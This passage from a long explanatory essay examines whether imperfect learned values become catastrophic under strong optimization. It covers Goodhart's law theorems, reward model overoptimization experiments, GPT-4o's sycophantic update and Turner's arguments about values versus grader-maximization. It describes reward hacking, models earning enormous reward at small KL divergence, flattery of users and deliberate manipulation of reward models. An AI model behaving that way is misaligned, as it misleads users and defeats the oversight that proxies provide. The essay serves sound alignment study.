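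Developers normally measure error as an average over the training distribution. A low average guarantees low regret only if training gives every plan a reasonable chance of appearing. If each plan has probability at least p, and the average error is at most ε, then no single error exceeds ε/p, and the regret is at most 2ε/p. With a million equally likely plans, guaranteeing a regret of at most 4 would require an average error of at most 0.000002. If some plan never appears in training, p is zero, and even a perfect training score guarantees nothing about that plan, as in the coin example, where the agent behaved perfectly until someone moved the coin.

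John Wentworth concludes that these problems are about generalization, not approximation. He argues that a proxy that is roughly right everywhere is safe to maximize, and that trouble comes from a proxy that is roughly right only in one region. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target on some reference distribution does not establish that maximizing one maximizes the other. It adds that this does not mean every proxy is harmful or stronger optimization is always worse.

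Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several lines of the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network share a stretch of track, so it doesn't matter which one you take between two stations there. Further on the lines separate, and the red and green lines end far apart. Alexander thinks moral systems likewise agree on ordinary cases, such as giving to charity, because people built them to fit those cases, but disagree wildly about what an ideal universe would contain. Carlsmith does not think this proves that value is fragile, since one would need to say much more about when and why the agreement ends.

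### How far apart are two ideas of welfare?

As Wentworth points out, an error is small only by some measure. The two examples above used the largest error and the average error, and other measures can disagree with these completely. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a description of our values. This is about the smallest possible edit, yet maximizing the result produces the worst outcome available. Conversely, V = U + 1,000 is wrong by a thousand points about every plan, but an AI that maximizes it chooses the right plan.

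Regret is the measure that matters in the end, and only some errors contribute to it. Write X(x) = V(x) − U(x) for the error on plan x. The AI prefers a to the best plan b only if V(a) ≥ V(b), which rearranges to

U(b) − U(a) ≤ X(a) − X(b).

So the regret cannot exceed the amount by which V overrates the chosen plan relative to the best one. V can be very wrong about terrible plans without causing harm, as long as it still rates them below the good ones.

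Wentworth's toy model, in which people's judgement falls off faster in some directions than in others, shows this well. Suppose

U = −(x² + 100y²),

where x is how far the colour of people's houses is from ideal and y is how far their say over their own lives is from ideal. The best point is x = 0, y = 0. If a flawed V has its peak at x = 0.1, the AI goes there and people lose 0.1² = 0.01. If the peak is at y = 0.1 instead, they lose 100 × 0.1² = 1. If something prevents the AI from changing y at all, the second mistake costs nothing.

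In the house-colour case, the gap between V and U is 0.2x − 0.01, which grows without limit as x increases. The 2e bound would therefore guarantee nothing, though the regret is only 0.01. V is very inaccurate about extreme colours, but it still ranks them last. Maximizing is also safe in many other cases that the bound doesn't cover. *Formalizing the fragility of values* makes the same observation for a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function, where small changes to the parameters move the best point only a little. According to the note, a sizeable share of the approximations that an AI might really acquire would lead to catastrophe and another sizeable share to good outcomes, and much of the work of telling them apart is purely mathematical.

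Premise 4, that the error removes a critical part of welfare, is therefore more demanding than it looks. The error has to lie in a direction people care about strongly, and the AI has to be able to move the world in that direction.

An error that is small compared with the largest reward can still exceed the average reward an agent can achieve. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a valuable goal worth a large reward M, but doing so commits it to a very long wait in an ordinary state. On the way is an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the valuable one. Suppose a proxy reward gives the agent M/20 for each moment it spends at the instrumental goal. If the wait lasts about a thousand moments, an agent that reaches the valuable goal averages about M/1,000 per moment, while one that stays at the instrumental goal averages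 M/20, fifty times as much. An agent that optimizes the proxy therefore stays there for ever and never achieves anything of value.

The 2e bound still holds here. When an agent acts over many moments, the bound limits the regret per moment, and an error of M/20 allows a regret of M/10. But no agent could have gained more than about M/1,000 per moment, so this one can lose all of that gain and stay well within the bound. An AI that cared mostly about patients recovering, and very slightly about their being in treatment, might have this problem, because a patient recovers once but can be in treatment every day.

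### When selection favours the error

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes the proxy. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cannot see the true goal and so permits only states whose proxy score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold produces two of the effects they distinguish.

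In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Suppose a plan's true welfare and the error in its score are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. A plan that scores 40 points above average is then, on average, only 32 points better than average, because true welfare is expected to account for 10²/(10² + 5²), or 80%, of those 40 points. Higher scores still mean better plans on average, so an AI whose only problem was regressional Goodhart would do slightly less good than its scores predicted but would not do anything horrifying.

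*Extremal Goodhart* is more serious because the relation between score and welfare changes among extreme plans. Whether this happens can depend on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so a few people own thousands of times the average, while nobody is five times as tall as the average person.

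The effect of selecting for high scores depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose true welfare is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a score measures it with a typical error of about 5 points. If the error follows a bell curve, selecting for ever higher scores brings average welfare close to 100. If it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5, average welfare levels off at 95. If it follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, average welfare rises at first and then falls back to 50, the average without selection.

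A plan that scores at least 10,000 must get at least 9,900 points from error, because welfare contributes at most 100. Under a power law, an error of 9,900 is hardly more likely than one of 10,000, so a perfect plan is hardly more likely than a worthless one to reach the threshold. Under the exponential distribution, the smaller error is nearly 500 million times as likely, so perfect plans vastly outnumber worthless ones among those that reach the threshold.

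El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results for several distributions of welfare and error. When both follow power laws and welfare has the heavier tail, the score remains an excellent guide to welfare even under strong selection. If the error has the heavier tail, score and welfare eventually become negatively correlated among the top plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how much selection is safe when the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law. If the correlation between score and goal is 0.99, problems begin when selecting roughly the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

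Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give more general conditions. Suppose V = U + X, with U and X independent, and consider only plans for which V is at least t. If

- U has a finite average,
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and
- the tail of U is enough lighter that tᵖ · P(U > t) / P(X > t) goes to 0 for some p > 1,

then as t grows, the average U of the selected plans returns to the average U of all plans. If instead P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to 0, so that the error's tail is very light, and U has a finite average but no upper limit, the average U of the selected plans grows without limit.

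Whether the first result is "catastrophic", as Kwa and colleagues call it, depends on what an average plan is like. If the plans are replies from a language model, an average one is harmless and mildly useful, but if they are arrangements of all the matter within reach, an average one contains no people. The theorem shows how strong optimization (premise 5) can cancel out the benefit of an approximately right idea of welfare. It supports premise 6 only if people would reject the average plan within the AI's reach.

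The theorem is also relevant to how developers keep a post-trained model close to its pre-trained version. They usually penalize *KL divergence*, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the pre-trained model, another model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a model behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely produces an output with an enormous reward.

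Suppose optimization changes a model so that one output in 100,000 is worth a million points, which adds about 10 points to its average. If the original model exceeded a million points with probability 10⁻¹⁸, as it would when the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, the KL divergence of the changed model from the original is only about 0.0003. If that chance were exp(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10. When welfare and error are independent and both light-tailed, and welfare has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues show that relaxing the KL penalty produces arbitrarily high welfare.

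They also looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to large samples of text, and the tails appeared to be light. But independence probably fails in practice, and without it a light tail offers much less comfort. In one of their examples, true welfare follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Plans within one point of the average have errors with standard deviation 2, and V is exactly right about all the others. So V is correct on average at every level of welfare, and no error is heavy-tailed. But a truly excellent plan can only score what it deserves, while a mediocre one can score highly through luck. At a threshold of 6, the lucky mediocre plans outnumber the excellent ones by about a million to one. As the threshold rises, average welfare never gets above 1, when it would have grown without limit if the errors had been independent. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit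 as 0, but it is actually 1, because plans near the top of the mediocre range need slightly less luck.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of welfare, but have heavier tails for worse plans. As the score required for selection rises, the average welfare of the selected plans falls towards minus infinity, because the highest scores come mostly from terrible plans. An AI that judged welfare by expressed satisfaction might make errors like these, because the plans it misjudges most, such as drugging people or frightening them into praising it, are also among the worst.

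Feedback between an algorithm and its users could produce errors like this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender for a user whose tastes drift towards content already seen. The measure used to choose among algorithms underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly generated algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on the true goal, but the one with the highest measured score got 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this very simple model only as an illustration.

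Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove results without assuming that the goal and the error are independent. If the two follow a joint bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, stronger selection keeps increasing the goal whatever their correlation. But the paper also describes a case where a light-tailed goal is linked to a heavy-tailed error and stronger selection pushes the goal towards its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster here when the error's tail is lighter. The result therefore depends on which plans have the large errors as well as on the shape of the tail.

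Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can know in advance which case applies to a general-purpose AI, because finding the tail of the error would require the mathematical description of the true goal that developers lack. They think harmful optimization is a plausible default because an error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained, and they conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. Their reason for expecting large errors is sensible, but not knowing the tail is not evidence that it is heavy. People also don't need a formula for welfare to recognize that a particular plan is terrible, so they can learn something about the errors by examining high-scoring plans. How well this works depends on whether people can tell a terrible plan from a good one when the AI describes it.

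### An idea of welfare that leaves something out

In Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, the error is an omission. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which omissions are always harmful. In its model, the world has L attributes that people care about, and a robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. Welfare increases continuously with each attribute, and the proxy increases continuously with each attribute it includes. Limited resources constrain which combinations of attributes are possible, and increasing any attribute always uses some of those resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

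The theorem requires that, for every level of welfare, the set of possible worlds at least that good is *compact*. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Maximizing any such proxy then eventually brings welfare down to any given level, however low, provided that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee.

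Suppose there are two attributes, how satisfied people say they are, *s*, and how much say they have over their own lives, *c*. Resources limit their sum to 2, and true welfare is

U = −exp(−s) − exp(−c).

Welfare U rises with both attributes, s and c, but each addition helps less than the one before. The best division is s = c = 1, where U is about −0.74. A robot that maximizes only s takes everything it can from c. If c can fall to 0, U becomes −1.1. If c can fall to −2, U becomes −7.4, and at −5 it is about −148. If welfare were s + c instead, any division that used up the resources would be equally good, and leaving c out of the robot's objective would do no harm. The compactness condition fails in this case, because the robot can keep trading one attribute for the other without making things worse.

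The theorem supports premise 6 because it proves, under stated conditions, what that premise assumes about competition for resources. It also helps explain the critical parts of premise 3. An attribute can be critical because losing more of it does more harm the scarcer it gets, even if losing a little today would hardly matter.

However, the theorem covers only proxies that ignore an attribute completely, and Katja Grace doubted that learning would often produce such errors. Suppose that in the same example the robot's goal includes c but gives it too little weight. With 80% of the proper weight, the robot chooses about s = 1.11 and c = 0.89, and U falls by only 0.005. With 10%, U is about −1.3, and with 1%, about −3.7. U falls without limit only as the weight approaches zero. In this model, even an AI that gave people's say over their lives a tenth of its proper weight would do far less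 harm than one that had never learned to value it.

The theorem also assumes that the robot's goal is fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that steady improvement is possible if a person can regularly replace the proxy. The person includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, lets the robot work for a while, and then chooses again. The guarantee requires a robot that reduces an omitted attribute only to increase one in its goal, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not interfere with the updates. If a robot might waste resources arbitrarily, the safest policy in the worst case is to turn it off immediately. The argument therefore depends more on premise 7, that nobody corrects the idea of welfare in time, than the other theorems suggest.

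### How much must an AI learn?

A goal that is right about every outcome would need a lot of information about what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much of that information a goal needs just to be safe. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed goal defined over outcomes. They compare it with two agents that know nothing about what people want. One also knows nothing about the world, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other knows the world well but pursues an arbitrary goal, so it rearranges things in a way nobody wants. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it is worse than some safety threshold between the results of these two agents.

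Their theorem puts a lower limit on the number of bits about people's wishes that a safe goal must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) · [ s · log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) · log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q)) ].

Here s is the safety threshold, and q is the average value that the capable agent achieves with an unrelated goal, plus half a standard deviation. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the goal has to identify enough safe outcomes to cover the different environments the agent might face.

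If s is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger number, suggesting that describing a single outcome could take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of them. But the bracket in the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long one takes to describe. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, singling out a safe one takes about 7 bits, however complicated the outcome is. The amount of information becomes unmanageable only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or p is far smaller than one in a million.

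The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent of each other and unrelated to which outcomes the agent can reach. If values are independent, learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Human welfare is different, because someone who learns that curing one patient is good has learned a great deal about curing others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes in the same group share a value but knowing about one group still reveals nothing about the next. So the theorem supports the premise that the content of a learned care will be wrong (premise 2), and the claim that the error will be harmful, only to the extent that learning about welfare fails to generalize. Wentworth had already identified whether such learning generalizes as the important question.

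Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that pursues its goal but is penalized for departing from the best behaviour available to someone who knows neither the world nor people's wishes. Suppose some of these uninformed behaviours would turn out better than others. Then, for any limit above zero on how much information a goal can contain, some goal within that limit improves on the uninformed behaviour if the penalty is strong enough. A poor goal can therefore be useful to an agent that does not pursue it too hard, as the table of a million plans also suggested. But the theorem does not show how to find the right penalty. In the table, the best number of draws was about a thousand, and calculating it required knowing that exactly one plan in the million was faulty.

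## Evidence from learned judgements that are optimized hard

In the example, we assumed that the table of a million plans contained one faulty plan. The errors in a real learned concept have to be found empirically, and the best-known dispute about them concerns pictures of faces.

### Drawing a face and finding the most face-like image

Katja Grace doubts that learning often omits a whole component, partly because of how well software has learned human faces. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that one could equally call faces fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but software that has learned from photographs almost never does. On This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated portraits, almost none of the faces look malformed, though she did once see one made of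 neon green goo. If an AI learned her values as well as this software learned faces, she thinks it might carry them out better than she does. She also expects the remaining error to shrink with more data.

Nate Soares replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He explained that if you ask these systems for the most face-like thing possible, the result does not look much like a human face.

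The two were talking about different operations. The website's software comes from training two networks against each other. A *generator* turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a *classifier* scores how likely an image is to be a real photograph. *Sampling* a portrait uses only the generator, which turns new random numbers into a face about as ordinary as the ones in the training photographs. *Maximizing* means searching for the image that the classifier rates most face-like, by keeping the classifier fixed and adjusting the pixels step by step in whatever direction raises the score. When researchers do this to networks that recognize images, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns to which the network responds very strongly.

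The mathematics of the training game helps explain the difference. In its standard version, the ideal classifier gives an image x the score

p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)),

where p(x) is how often x occurs among real photographs and g(x) is how often the generator produces it. A picture of coloured static occurs in neither group, so the formula gives 0/0, and training leaves the score of that picture open. Sampling almost never reaches such images, but a search for high scores can go straight to them.

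One commenter on Grace's essay read "most face-like" as "most probable". The random numbers that go into StyleGAN2, a face generator, follow a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable input is a list of zeros. The commenter reported that this produces a normal face. Another commenter replied that this was the wrong test, because someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one, which would be a single word. Their standard of quality must therefore stay accurate for the essays that a hard search finds, which is much more difficult than being accurate for typical essays.

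A defender of Grace replied that nobody makes portraits by maximizing a classifier, so the failure Soares described doesn't arise no matter how good the generators get. The defender expected future AI systems to work more like the generators than like a search for the highest score.

Grace's faces are decent evidence against premise 4, that the error removes a critical part of welfare, because they show that learning from many examples can capture a complicated concept without dropping a major piece. They don't refute Soares's reply, which is about what a wide search finds (premises 5 and 6). An AI that worked like the face generator would do the sort of thing that caring agents typically do, but an AI that searched for whatever its concept of care rated highest might do something no caring agent has ever done. Shard theorists dispute that a caring AI would search in this way.

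Failing Soares's test may not show that a concept is defective, either. Another commenter expected that an image tuned to maximally excite one person's face-detecting circuits would look just as eerie, yet those circuits work well for people.

Welfare is also harder to judge than faces, which people recognize at a glance and nearly always agree on. In an earlier exchange about Grace's argument, John Wentworth said that disagreements about values feel different in kind from disagreements about what counts as a tree. Some plans might look wonderful to people, and so to an AI that learned from their judgements, but still be awful.

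### Pushing a reward model until it fails

*Best-of-n* is a procedure between sampling and maximizing. A language model writes n answers to the same question, and a reward model, trained to stand in for human raters, picks the one it scores highest. With n = 1 this is pure sampling, and the search widens as n grows.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far one can trust a learned judgement. The experiment would have required an enormous number of human ratings, so the researchers used a large reward model, which they called the *gold* model, in place of people. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network),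 and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.

They asked the system the same riddle many times: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked.

| Answers to choose from | The proxy's pick | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
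| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picked the right answer from ten candidates, but from a hundred it picked a nonsensical one that it scored far higher. Results from single questions are noisy, and here the gold score recovers at the end. The gold model is also a flawed judge of riddles, since it rates the pothole above the sponge. These experiments measure how a proxy departs from the gold model. Any gap between the gold model and what people want is additional, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

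To compare different amounts of optimization, they used the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and π(y) is the new one, it equals

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The KL is zero if the model has not changed. If a model now gives only answers that the original gave one time in a thousand, its KL from the original is log 1,000, or about 6.9. For best-of-n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

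Averaged over many questions, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of KL, and setting the original model's gold score to zero, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold score well:

- best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they turn into losses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

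The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. If the peak comes at a thousand answers, the gain under the formula falls to zero at about 50 billion answers. The decline is therefore slow when measured in answers, and nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that far. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

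Random, well-behaved noise in the proxy could not by itself have lowered the average gold score. Such noise causes regressional Goodhart, which makes gains smaller than they look but does not reverse them. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

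### What more data and larger models buy

Bigger proxies did better in the 2022 experiments, and the improvement was smooth enough to predict. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. When the model being optimized was enlarged from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores stayed about the same. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a more capable model to find a judge's mistakes sooner, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

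They also tried the usual KL penalty during reinforcement learning. It made training settle earlier but gave no better gold score at a given KL, so its effect was much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured the effect Grace expects, that errors shrink with data. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Each proxy was trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, the researchers recorded the highest gold score reached with any amount of selection. For the smallest proxies, this peak closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit).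 A straight line in M fitted badly (R² = 0.571).

This growth is extremely slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, and getting the same improvement again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. Log M fitted the smallest proxies about as well, and on that formula 150 million comparisons would be enough, which is still a lot of human judgements.

The theory in the paper gives a simple reason. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If the quality of one answer can't be inferred from the quality of others, the best anyone can do is pick the best of those 2M, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the draws increase. But real reward models do generalize from one answer to another, and these had to because the test prompts were new, so the theory may not be the true explanation of the fit. The trend still held when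 Aouad and colleagues added random noise that flipped about a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning. They have not yet tested it with human judgements or by training a model against the proxies.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same d · (α − β · log d) curve fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

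Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback during optimization helps. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that retraining it k times adds a gain of β · d · log k, so a hundred rounds would add only twice as much as ten. Wolf and colleagues later concluded, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), that retraining slows the decline and that each round helps less than the one before.

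*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which selecting answers with an imperfect proxy can produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement, as well as a rise followed by a fall. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that selection favours. The paper also cites a 2026 case in which a change to a system's prompt raised a score for the quality of its stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had started to imitate the wording that the score rewarded, and it identified defects no more precisely than before.

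### Approval in place of good: GPT-4o in April 2025

The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users is the best-documented case of a learned stand-in failing in a widely used product, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The update included a reward signal based on users' ratings, changes to the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own. The ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

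OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback clearly showed that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how much they used the product. These measures are similar to the signal the company had just added to training. If approval is a misleading guide to what is good for users, training on it improves the test results while making the model more wrong about what is good for them. None of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt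 slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the numbers look good.

This case resembles the AI whose care tracks expressed satisfaction, and it went wrong without extreme optimization. But it is not a clean experiment, because nobody varied how strongly the ratings counted, several things changed at once, and the explanation is the company's own early assessment. Premise 7, that nobody corrects the concept in time, also failed here, because OpenAI had the old model and could switch back.

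In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published first, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The proposed remedies included a better proxy, which would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would probably catch flattery that people come to regret, though it would miss a dependence on the chatbot that people never regret but would have refused if they had seen it coming.

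### From an outside score to an AI's own care

In all of these cases, the judgement is outside the model being optimized. A reward model scores answers, and training or selection favours those that score well. The fragility argument depends on the AI searching for the option that its own concept of welfare rates highest. The experiments are therefore direct evidence about an AI that cares for humans only if it treats that care as a score to maximize.

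These experiments are better evidence about the quality of learned concepts. The 2022 proxies had some advantages, since their 90,000 labels were perfectly consistent and came from the same judge that later marked the results. Selecting for high proxy scores still turned up answers that the proxies badly overrated. An AI that learns about welfare from people gets labels that conflict with each other and are sometimes wrong. But those proxies were tiny by current standards, and larger ones held up better. A very capable AI's idea of welfare would draw on everything else the AI knows, so its judgement might improve along with its ability to search. The experiments don't show which would improve faster.

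Every answer in these experiments also comes from a language model that mostly writes sensible text, so the worst result of picking the best of 60,000 is a silly or unhelpful reply. That limit on the damage would not apply to an AI acting in the world, which could create situations unlike anything in its training. The search is also far weaker than premise 5 assumes, since choosing among 60,000 paragraphs is a much smaller task than designing institutions or technologies that nobody has thought of.

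Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their curves, which they expect may break down once models can manipulate the reward model on purpose. The models they tested were too weak to do so. Deliberate manipulation is a danger when a capable AI wants a high score from somebody else's judge. An AI acting on its own care would have no motive to fool its own judgement, but it could still come across a plan that it sincerely but wrongly rated as wonderful.

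## Caring about something and maximizing a score for it

The fragility argument assumes that an AI searches very widely and acts on whatever scores highest under its own concept of welfare (premise 5). People rarely treat what they care about this way. A father who loves his daughter doesn't search every imaginable day for the one that would give him the strongest sense of being a good father. In several essays from late 2022, Alex Turner argued that an AI that cared about something would not do this either, however capable it became.

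### Values as influences on decisions

Turner thinks of a value as an influence on decisions. The main example is a fondness for candy, which might consist of a few thousand small rules built up over a lifetime of experience. One rule makes a person reach for candy when they see it. Another makes getting candy a goal when they are hungry, their blood sugar is low and candy seems obtainable. A third makes their mouth water when they hear the word "candy".

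If you deleted the mouth-watering rule, the person would still value candy. They would probably still value it if you deleted many other rules, changed how strongly each one affects their choices, or made some active at a slightly lower level of hunger. Turner doesn't think it makes sense to call such a value perfect or imperfect. Two people with somewhat different ideas of what counts as candy will both go on buying it.

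An AI's care for humans might be similar. Suppose it consists of thousands of learned tendencies, such as softening its tone when someone is upset, double-checking the dose of a medicine, and avoiding plans that would leave a family homeless. If training had never taught the AI to soften its tone, it would be less tactful, but families would be just as safe. Such care seems more like the phone book with a missing page than Yudkowsky's telephone number, because losing one tendency can leave the others intact.

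Turner accepts that some changes destroy a value. If you replaced the concept of candy with the concept of a flower in every rule, the person would eat flowers when hungry. For the value to survive, its central concept must stay roughly intact, and the rules must be active often enough and in enough kinds of situation. Charles Foster, who discussed the essay with Turner, pointed out that an influence that training creates in one context may be inactive in another where people would want it. For example, an AI that is considerate toward whoever it is talking to might not consider people when planning a power grid.

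An AI that gives variety somewhat too little weight is like someone with a few candy rules missing. An AI whose care tracks only expressed satisfaction has the wrong concept in every rule, although, unlike the flower, this concept picks out the right cases nearly all the time. So the candy example is a good reason to doubt that small errors usually remove a critical part of welfare (premise 4), but it gives little reason to doubt this when the error is in the central concept.

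### Working hard and seeming to work hard

According to Turner, an agent's values steer its search for plans, but the agent does not search for plans that make those values as active as possible. A person's candy rule need not assign a number to every possible future, so there may be nothing in the person's head to maximize. A search for whatever most excites the part of the person's brain that responds to candy would probably find a bizarre stimulus, much as a search for the most face-like image finds meaningless patterns, but this would not make the person any less fond of candy.

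Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well (the "value-child"), or about doing whatever *she would judge* to be working hard and behaving well (the "evaluation-child").

At first both boys study. As evaluation-child gets cleverer, he learns to predict his mother's judgements, including the mistaken ones. She has a crush on his gym teacher, so plans that involve the gym teacher seem slightly better to her than they should, and he begins to spend less time working and more time near the gym teacher. Eventually he discovers that if he writes a strange sequence of scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. To keep him studying, she would need sound judgement about every plan he could ever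 think of. Value-child has no reason to make the scribbles, because making them isn't working hard. He also tries to keep his values from drifting as he grows up, since a lazier version of him would work less.

A *grader* is a procedure that scores plans, and Turner objects to agents whose main or only aim is a high score from one. The grader can be the agent's own judgement. If you think of five things to do with your brother and pick the one that sounds most fun, you use your judgement to choose, but your goal is to have fun with him. Someone whose only goal was to find the plan they would *rate* as most fun might do best to impair their judgement until everything seemed extremely fun.

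Training on users' approval could likewise produce an AI that cares whether people are doing well, or one that cares whether its trainers would say that they are. The second doesn't care about people in the sense used here, and the experiments with proxy reward models apply most directly to it.

### Why an AI would avoid fooling itself

The option an agent rates highest tends to be one it has overrated, as in regressional Goodhart. Turner calls this the *optimizer's curse* and thinks that no one can escape it completely, but that it is usually mild. Someone who chooses among three research projects while in a bad mood may reject the best one, but the loss is small. The curse becomes dangerous when an agent searches so widely that it finds plans whose value it vastly overestimates.

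An agent that can think about its own thinking has a reason not to search for whichever plan it would rate highest. Turner imagines an AI that wants to make diamonds. It could improve its methods of synthesis, or it could explore plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, which might trick it into believing that a useless plan makes lots of diamonds. The AI can predict that being tricked wouldn't produce diamonds, so it works on synthesis. Similarly, an AI that cared about people could predict that a plan that only fooled it wouldn't help them.

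Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, put the idea more formally. Suppose an agent wants U to be high but can only estimate it, using a rating V. The agent can also rate the plan "search very widely and take the option with the highest V". If it knows that V is sometimes wrong, it will expect this plan to do badly on U, so it won't carry the plan out.

In the earlier table of a million plans, an AI that knew one of its ratings was badly wrong would stop after about a thousand draws, because it wanted the welfare. Nobody would have to make it use *soft optimization*, which means choosing a good option without searching for the highest-scoring one.

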